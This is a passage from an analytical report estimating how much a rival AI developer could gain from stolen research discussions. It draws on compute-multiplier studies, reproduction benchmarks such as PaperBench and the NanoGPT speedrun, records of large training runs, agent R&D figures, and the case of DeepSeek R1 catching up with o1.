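| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | $476 million |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with public methods and data | 1.57× | $637 million |

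Both sets of experiments tested only public techniques, so they provide little evidence about the techniques that leading labs keep secret. Jared Kaplan, who can see one lab's secrets as Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If Anthropic is right, a rival could steal that efficiency advantage.

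Some of the most valuable ideas improve post-training rather than pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After pretraining, the three predicted text almost equally well, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. An estimate based only on pretraining would miss these gains.

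The pace may also be increasing. OpenAI recently published the prediction errors of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that these errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this, and the models' capabilities have not accelerated as much.

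### Gains that appear only at large scale

A compute multiplier often varies with the size of the training run. Many techniques help little in a small run and much more in a large one, so a stolen idea can be worth less to a rival with fewer chips.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to an early kind of transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Other techniques, such as better ways of adjusting the weights, gave roughly the same gain at every size the researchers tested, usually less than twofold.

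By one estimate, all the changes considered made training 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. For very small models, all the techniques tested in the experiments together made training only about eight times more efficient.

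Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of scale changed over the years, and found the effect negligible. But newer models were usually larger too, so it is hard to tell from historical data whether a gain came from a model's date or its size. Experiments can separate the two, but the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million weights. The factor of 352 therefore depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured trend would change it considerably.

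*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case of an idea that is useless without enough chips. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

If a new idea raises *A* from 10 to 100, a leader with *T* = 100 goes from 10 × 100 = 1,000 to 100 × 100 = 10,000, a tenfold gain. A rival with *T* = 10 has 10 × 10 = 100 before stealing the idea and still has 100 afterwards, because its compute is now the limit.

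Most real techniques probably lose value more gradually as runs get smaller. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example for a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The multiplier is 1.1 for a run of 10^20 operations and 4 for a run of 10^25. If it grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, limited to 10^24 operations, still gets a multiplier of about 3.1, which is less than a quarter below the leader's 4.

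Kaplan's figures also suggest that many rivals could afford a run large enough to use the best methods. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for export to China, can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If a developer achieves a quarter of that speed and pays $2 an hour for each chip, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million. The cost would be higher if much of the training were reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. Several companies and governments could still afford a run of this size, but they would have to learn how to get as much out of it as Anthropic does.

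Scale also affects which ideas a rival can find through its own tests. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a technique that looks modest in a small test may be transformative in a large run, and one that hurts small models might help large ones. A developer without many chips could test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. From stolen discussions, it could learn that the idea worked better as the leader's models grew, which it could not have found in its own small tests.

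### The cost of finding out what works

Many ideas for improving AI are already in published papers or would occur to any good researcher. Finding out which ones work takes more resources than coming up with them, and stolen discussions can reveal the answer.

Suppose each idea has a 1 in 20 chance of working, independently of the others, and costs $5 million to test. A lab would need 20 tests on average to find one that works, costing $100 million. A rival that learns which idea works can confirm it with one $5 million test, saving $95 million on average.

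The thief also avoids the risk of bad luck, which can push a lab's spending well above the average. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of success, a lab that runs 20 tests has a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) of finding nothing. After 60 tests and $300 million, that chance is still about 5 per cent.

Stolen messages can save a rival money even if they reveal only which ideas failed. If a rival has 20 ideas and knows that exactly one will work, testing them in random order takes 10.5 tests on average, or $52.5 million at $5 million per test. If the messages show that ten of the ideas failed, the average falls to 5.5 tests, or $27.5 million, a saving of $25 million. But the leader may have abandoned a working idea because of a programming error or because it tested the idea on a model that was too small, and the rival would then wrongly rule it out.

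A lab spends far more on research of this kind than on training the models it releases. Building on an earlier Epoch AI estimate, Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. Only 9.6 per cent of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

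At $5 million each, that remaining $4.5 billion would pay for 900 tests. If one in 20 succeeded, they would yield 45 working ideas. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025. Even if MiniMax spent all of it on tests, that would pay for 28, with about a one in four chance that none succeeded. The price and success rate are invented, and real tests range from cheap runs on tiny models to very expensive ones. But the budget gap is real, and it suggests that a small rival has much more to gain from a leader's results than from its ideas.

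Compute for experiments matters even to a rival with excellent researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

A rival with a research staff equal to the leader's but a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the leader's speed. Stolen results would let the rival close some of that gap without buying more chips. The model's exponents, including the 0.45 used here, are assumptions, and the model does not include learning from others.

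A rival who heard everything would still need to spend more than 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI did to match its models, because it would have to pay to make things that a listener cannot take, such as artificial training data. Denain and Wu also reasoned that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share on final training, because they can learn from leaders' papers and products. MiniMax's share was 22.6 per cent, which fits, but Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had a share of 12.3 per cent, close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent if the training of its video models is left out of the final runs, though that understates the true figure.

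Two companies that could learn a good deal from the leaders still spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final training. Papers and rumours may leave out the details that would save the most experiments, in which case stolen discussions would help more. Or developers may have to run most of these experiments on their own systems even when they know what worked elsewhere. Data from three companies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

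The Chinese developer DeepSeek's spending is another reason to be cautious about assuming that replication is cheap. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### How compact the secrets are

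In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some AI secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. If the most valuable secrets are this small, one careless conversation could reveal one. Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about spying, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that unpublished methods could be worth as much to a rival as a far larger computing cluster.

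The search calculation shows why a few lines could be worth so much. A change to one formula is quick to write down, but the lab may have spent $100 million on tests before it knew which change to make.

At least one valuable past insight was short enough to pass on in a sentence. It concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 an influential paper by Kaplan and others recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction reduced the compute needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of 3.7, which would lower the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $270 million. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, and it is unclear how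 many were.

The transformer is a more complicated example, although someone could explain its central idea in a short talk. Together, these two changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, which supports Amodei's view. But Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, which may account for much of the remaining progress.

Patel and Han tested this directly by combining methods and datasets from different years, training a model on each combination and comparing the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 operations, better data between 2019 and 2025 gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, while better model designs and training methods gave 3.7. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were collecting pages from across the web and training a separate program to predict which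 pages would improve a model.

A researcher could describe that change in a sentence too, but a thief who heard it would still have to collect the pages, build the filter and run it on an enormous amount of text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same general argument about data, but notes that changes in design and training had begun to matter more. One of its examples of these changes is Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Muon's core fits in a few dozen lines of code, so it is much closer to what Amodei described.

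The results on data conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to. Patel and Han started with 2019 methods, when developers had already switched to transformers, so their factor of 3.7 leaves out that switch, the largest gain in design. They also think that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Much of the work on model design has gone into making large runs possible, for example by keeping training from breaking down on huge numbers of chips, and small experiments cannot detect that benefit.

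Some of this work on large runs is far from compact because it belongs to the long training pipelines that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast with simple tricks. An eavesdropper might learn that the leader had stopped its runs from crashing, and roughly how, without getting most of the code that prevents the crashes.

Anthropic seems to believe that descriptions alone can help its competitors. It let the evaluation organisation METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts that Anthropic also credited human researchers with a jump in its models' capabilities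 earlier in the year, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". A company with so much to lose may be overcautious, so this is only weak evidence of how much the details would help a competitor.

Much of a lab's advantage may consist of many small improvements. Six independent ideas with a multiplier of 1.5 each would give 1.5^6, or about 11, together. A thief who overhears one idea gets only 1.5 and needs many more conversations to get the rest. Even then, the gains may overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the techniques they tested, the total gain was 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Patel and Han's figures show the same thing, since their yearly gain of 1.57 compounds to about 15 over six years, while 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44. So a rival that has heard about all six ideas still has to find out which ones are worth combining on its own models.

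## Whether AI techniques can be rebuilt from a description

A rival has to get each of the leader's ideas working from the stolen discussions before it can combine them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which engineers tried this with recordings of another lab's meetings. The nearest evidence comes from attempts by people and AI agents to rebuild published techniques from descriptions, without the original code.

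### One researcher and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) analysed his own attempts to implement the methods in 255 papers. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and he began work on them between 2012 and 2017. He wrote the code himself and excluded any paper if he had seen its authors' code before reproducing it. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent. One of them took him four and a half years, on and off.

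Raff compared 26 features of the papers and found that ten were correlated with whether he could reproduce them. The strongest correlation was with readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This is partly circular, since he was already likely to succeed with a paper he could implement that easily. He also reproduced papers more often if they gave the exact settings, and less often if they had many equations. Detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program in simplified code) helped, but he reproduced papers with only a terse list of steps less often than papers with no pseudocode. A summary in a meeting may often resemble the terse list.

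He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and with one of the 24 whose authors did not. He succeeded with 139, or 68 per cent, of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact, so he probably wrote mostly when he was stuck. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, which would exaggerate the value of a reply. Still, the gap is very large, and it agrees with what Collins found among laser builders. A thief cannot write to the authors, although a recording might include a colleague asking them the same question.

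Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. He did not record why his attempts failed, but looking back, he blamed unclear notation, missing steps and "minor" settings that mattered a great deal. This evidence comes from one person with his own strengths and interests, and a large AI lab could put a whole team on a single idea.

### A race to train a small model

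An open competition called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a more controlled test. Competitors train a small, 124-million-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes in May 2025. Each record comes with its code and a summary of the changes, so researchers know what every improvement was and how much time it saved.

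*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of these improvements into tasks for AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. An agent received the code for one record and had to match the next. It worked without hints or with one or more of three kinds: pseudocode for the change, a prose description, and a short imitation of a research paper. A language model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Each agent could spend up to 20 hours running versions of its code.

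The score is the share of the speedup that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.2, the agent recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes, or 40 per cent. Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each with five procedures for choosing which version of the code to work on next. The table gives the average share recovered, from the worst procedure to the best.

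| What the agent received | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less | 20% or less |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

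The top row roughly shows what a rival would find without stealing anything, so a hint's value is its improvement over that row. For o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, pseudocode at least doubled the result, while prose added little. The other three models also did better on average with pseudocode than with prose, but by smaller margins. A spoken explanation is closest to the prose, while engineers' messages often contain scraps of code. This is another reason to think stolen messages could be worth more than a recording of the same people talking.

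Extra information could also lower the scores of agents that were not good enough to use it. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and filled the code with bugs. In one task the agents needed a software tool that may have been too new for them to know. When Zhao and colleagues gave them a guide to it, o3-mini's score fell from 10 to 6 per cent.

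In the main test, every agent started from the record holder's code, which someone who stole only discussions would not have. Zhao and colleagues therefore also gave o3-mini all three hints but made it build on its own earlier attempts. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the correct code, it had recovered about 60 per cent of the second. A serious rival's code would work much better than the agent's did, but it would differ from the leader's, so a change that fits the leader's code may need a lot of work to fit the rival's.

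These models are several generations old, and no scores for newer ones on the same tasks seem to be public. Agents have since broken records in the competition itself. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving how the program moves data in and out of the chips' memory. Two earlier AI systems had gained 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. These gains are small, but nobody had described the changes behind them to the agents beforehand. Today's agents would probably recover much more than 46 per cent of the speedups in the 2025 test, partly because many of them will have been trained on the answers.

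### Rebuilding whole papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, in which agents have to repeat the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 requirements, such as running a particular experiment or matching a particular result. An agent's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. Agents may search the internet but may not look at the authors' code. Even these well-regarded papers were unclear in places, so the test includes clarifying notes from the authors for each one.

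In PaperBench's main test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6 per cent. The model led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. When o1 only had to write the code, without running it, it scored 43.4 per cent across all 20 papers, compared with 24.4 per cent on the full test with a similar set-up. It was much better at writing plausible code from a description than at getting that code to reproduce the paper's results.

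Scores have risen since, though less than one might expect. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that reached 33.7 per cent with the Chinese model GLM-5. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 reached 29.5 per cent in the same tests. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) scored 29.9 per cent for only $7.91 a paper. Chen and colleagues graded the work with a newer model than Starace and colleagues did, so the scores are not strictly comparable. None of these systems used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do considerably better.

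Part of the remaining difficulty is that important details in a paper may be implicit, scattered across sections or missing, as Chen and colleagues write. Liu and colleagues argue that if an agent guesses wrong about such a detail early on, it can build the mistake into everything that follows. Their system therefore first turns the paper into an explicit specification, which a person can correct before any agent writes code. A better source document can also help. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents given a research record designed for AI agents beat the baseline on 8 of 15 papers, tied on 5 and lost on 2.

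The difficulty extends beyond AI papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best agent earned 59 per cent of the partial credit but fully reproduced only 14 per cent of the results. The agents were weakest at checking whether their results were right.

A low score on PaperBench overstates a thief's difficulties in one way. The agents lose marks for every table and comparison they fail to reproduce, while a thief only needs the method to work on its own model. But getting half of the method's code right may bring none of the benefit.

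### What a large training run requires

A rival that has rebuilt a technique correctly still has to use it in a training run on thousands of chips. Engineers watch the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, which should fall fairly smoothly. When it suddenly jumps, they have to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to a saved copy of the weights.

Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model describes about 20 such jumps in the loss of the largest version and none in the smaller ones. After each jump, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. Bad data alone did not seem to explain the jumps, because the loss did not jump when they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy. So the engineers, rather like the inventors of the TEA laser, had something that worked without a full explanation.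 Anyone can now read about the remedy, but a team with only small models would not have had the chance to discover it.

Keeping the machines running is a separate skill. Meta's 2022 report on OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 chips, describes at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months. Meta also published the engineers' logbook. When training became unstable, they sometimes lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and restarted from an earlier copy. By 2024 software did much of this work, just as machines had taken over much of the skilled work of copying DNA. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, but only three needed significant manual work. An eavesdropper would not get that software, but might learn which failures to prepare for.

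Engineers also have to judge which data and experiments to trust. Meta found that adding high-quality data, including mathematics, at the end of training raised the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's score on a school mathematics test by 24 per cent, but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-weight version. Someone who overheard only the first result might spend months collecting such data for a large model that would gain little from it.

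Because Google and Meta published these accounts, a competent rival already knows many of the standard remedies. Outsiders have a harder time judging how much know-how the leading labs keep secret, since the labs now publish far less about their training runs. Their engineers presumably learn things from each large run that a rival could otherwise learn only by paying for its own.

### Whether AI agents can supply the missing know-how

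Much of the work of rebuilding a technique is reading logs, finding bugs and writing code, which AI agents can increasingly do. A thief might therefore give agents a stolen description and rely on them for the skills it leaves out.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best public figures on this, which cover the company's own coding agents. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures understate the progress if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate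 it if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

The agents' success varied greatly between kinds of work. From August to mid-October they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems. Meta's engineers had to do this by hand when training OPT-175B, and a rival with little experience could now get much of that skill from an agent. But noticing a problem is easier than deciding what to do about it, and missing one in a run on thousands of chips can be very expensive.

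The agents succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for inference and for serving models to users. Even a rival with no customers needs fast inference code, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce enormous numbers of attempts at each kind of task. *InferenceBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in older agents. When they tried to make models run faster, they did worse overall than an automated search without an agent. Their speed gains and failure rates also depended on the model they were working on.

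A success rate of 46 per cent is more useful when success is easy to recognise. A thief who had overheard the size of the leader's gain could tell when an agent had matched it. If attempts were independent, three tries at a task would give a chance of 1 − 0.54^3, or about 84 per cent, that at least one worked. The real chance would be lower, since an agent that misreads a description once may well misread it again. But if a project needs three such tasks in a row and no one checks the work in between, the chance that all three succeed first time is 0.46^3, or about 10 per cent, again assuming independence.

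OpenAI's agents also had advantages that a thief's would lack. They worked on OpenAI's own systems, for researchers who knew the code and could choose suitable tasks. The figures therefore show how much agents add to a lab that already has the know-how. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 per cent. That suggests a smaller team with good agents could do much of the work of a larger one.

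Agents also have knowledge from the published literature. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents post-trained small models by themselves. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, now about a year old, raised the average score from 7.5 to 19.7 per cent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such abilities are also getting harder to measure, so published tests may lag well behind what a rival's agents can do.

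AI agents could also help sort the stolen material. The Stasi needed specialists to pick out the few valuable items, whereas a language model can search a year of transcripts in a few hours for every mention of a training method. It would miss some things an expert would notice, but the expert would then have much less to read.

A rival that steals nothing can use the same AI agents. Better agents make stolen discussions easier to use, but they also reduce the time that some of those discussions save, because the rival would have found the techniques sooner anyway. Which effect is larger probably depends on the secret. Agents can rediscover a small code change by testing many versions with little compute, but they would need far more to rediscover a result that the leader got from a very large training run.

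### From small experiments to frontier runs

The experiments with agents are far smaller than the work a thief would have to do. A speedrun takes minutes on eight chips, so an agent can make a mistake, see it and try again many times in a day. A lab cannot practise a frontier training run this way, and some problems, like the spikes in PaLM's training loss, appear only in the largest models.

Small experiments can lead to useful methods for large models. Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun developed Muon, a compact method for adjusting a model's weights, and the Chinese developer Moonshot later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Although Moonshot had the full published method, it needed its own engineers and experiments to modify Muon so that training stayed stable at that size.

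The tests may also overstate how hard rebuilding would be for a leading developer. PaperBench agents typically worked alone on a single chip for a day or less, while a leading developer has months, plenty of chips and engineers who have already trained large models. It could probably rebuild a compact change from a good description in days or weeks, if it can test the change in small runs.

The thief's engineers would have more trouble with a technique that showed no gain in a small test, because they would not know whether they had built it wrongly, whether it did not suit their model, or whether it only helped in larger runs. A recording of the leader's researchers comparing runs of different sizes could help settle this by showing what a correct version should do at each size.

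## How fast AI developers catch up without stealing

Stealing research discussions can save a rival at most the time it would have needed to learn the same things without stealing. The faster AI developers catch up anyway, the less time stolen discussions can save them.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare closed models, which companies let people use but not copy, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these measurements overlap with comparisons between China and the United States.

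*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. It measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The lag on release day is therefore lower than the average lag over time.

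Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test favours the open-weight model, which only has to beat the closed one in 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

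The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a longer lag. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as exam questions. It assumed that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. DeepSeek's model came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it seemed to be only two months behind. A comparison with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 helps to show why. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of it. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

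| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model with closed models | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, with closed models | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models with closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
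| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, partly on private tests | About 8 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated estimates of a six- to 12-month lag as out of date. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar weakness in GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

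The best Chinese developers seem to be about three months behind on familiar public tests and six to eight months behind on tests they could not easily prepare for. But all these measurements start when a closed model goes on sale. A lab may have had the model, or the idea behind it, for much longer, and someone listening to its meetings would not have to wait for the launch.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

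The best-known case of catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, known as a reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition on the first attempt, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

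OpenAI kept the full method secret but revealed a good deal about it. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time spent on each answer. It also published a few complete chains of thought, although it hid the model's chains of thought from users. It did not describe the training data, how it scored the model's attempts, or whether the model searched through many possible lines of reasoning.

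Several of the ingredients were already public. Researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps, and that a model can improve by training on its own successful reasoning. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, called GRPO, in February 2024. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

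advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the model's 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The method saves computing power because it doesn't need a second model to judge how promising each attempt is.

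DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper describing the method. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, its researchers applied GRPO directly to their pretrained V3 model and rewarded it only for using the right format and reaching a correct final answer, which a program could check. Accuracy on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, they first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 examples. They also reported that two popular ideas, a model that grades each step of the reasoning and a tree search over possible steps, had not worked for them.

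In a version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That does not include the cost of V3 or the failed experiments.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released the o1 preview, and had shown an early version after 69 days. But the lag depends on which version of o1 is used for comparison. R1 came out 46 days after the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, and the two scored about the same in DeepSeek's own tests. On Epoch AI's index, an improved R1 from May 2025 still scored slightly below the full o1, 142.2 to 142.7. That would make the lag more than five months, but the difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

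The main dispute is over whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this. DeepSeek replied, in material published with the *Nature* paper, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but it accepted that the web pages used to train V3 contained some text generated by those models. OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought, so copying them in bulk would have been difficult, but o1's final answers could still have helped DeepSeek.

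Moonshot's experience suggests that DeepSeek did not need a stolen recipe. Moonshot published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Like R1, it relied on reinforcement learning without tree search or step-by-step grading. Once both companies knew from OpenAI that this kind of training worked, capable researchers could find a simple version of it within months. Hiroshima similarly showed Soviet scientists that an atomic bomb could work, but OpenAI also told its rivals roughly which method it had used.

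It is unclear how much time the announcement itself saved DeepSeek, which had been using reinforcement learning for mathematics since at least February 2024 and might have built a reasoning model fairly soon anyway. The announcement may have mattered most to managers deciding how many chips to give the work, because an idea that competes with dozens of others gets far more computing power once a rival has shown that it works.

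Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, which could solve some mathematics problems, and later press reports described o1 as its successor. R1 came out 14 months after the Reuters report. A rival with recordings of OpenAI's meetings in late 2023 might have saved much more than 130 days, if OpenAI's researchers already knew which version of the idea would work.

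### Papers, people and model outputs

After R1, the secret spread quickly because DeepSeek had published it. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30 of computing. Stealing the same method from OpenAI at that point would have been almost worthless. Leading American labs publish much less than they used to about how they train their models, but a method stops being secret once any competitor publishes a similar one.

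AI developers can learn details that papers leave out by hiring researchers from competitors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee that researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets between companies in their heads (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Meta is a good example of how hiring can help a company that already has chips. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, it recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly for enormous sums. Its Muse Spark model of April 2026 scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about level with the Claude model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. Meta also reorganised its research and spent heavily on computing, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

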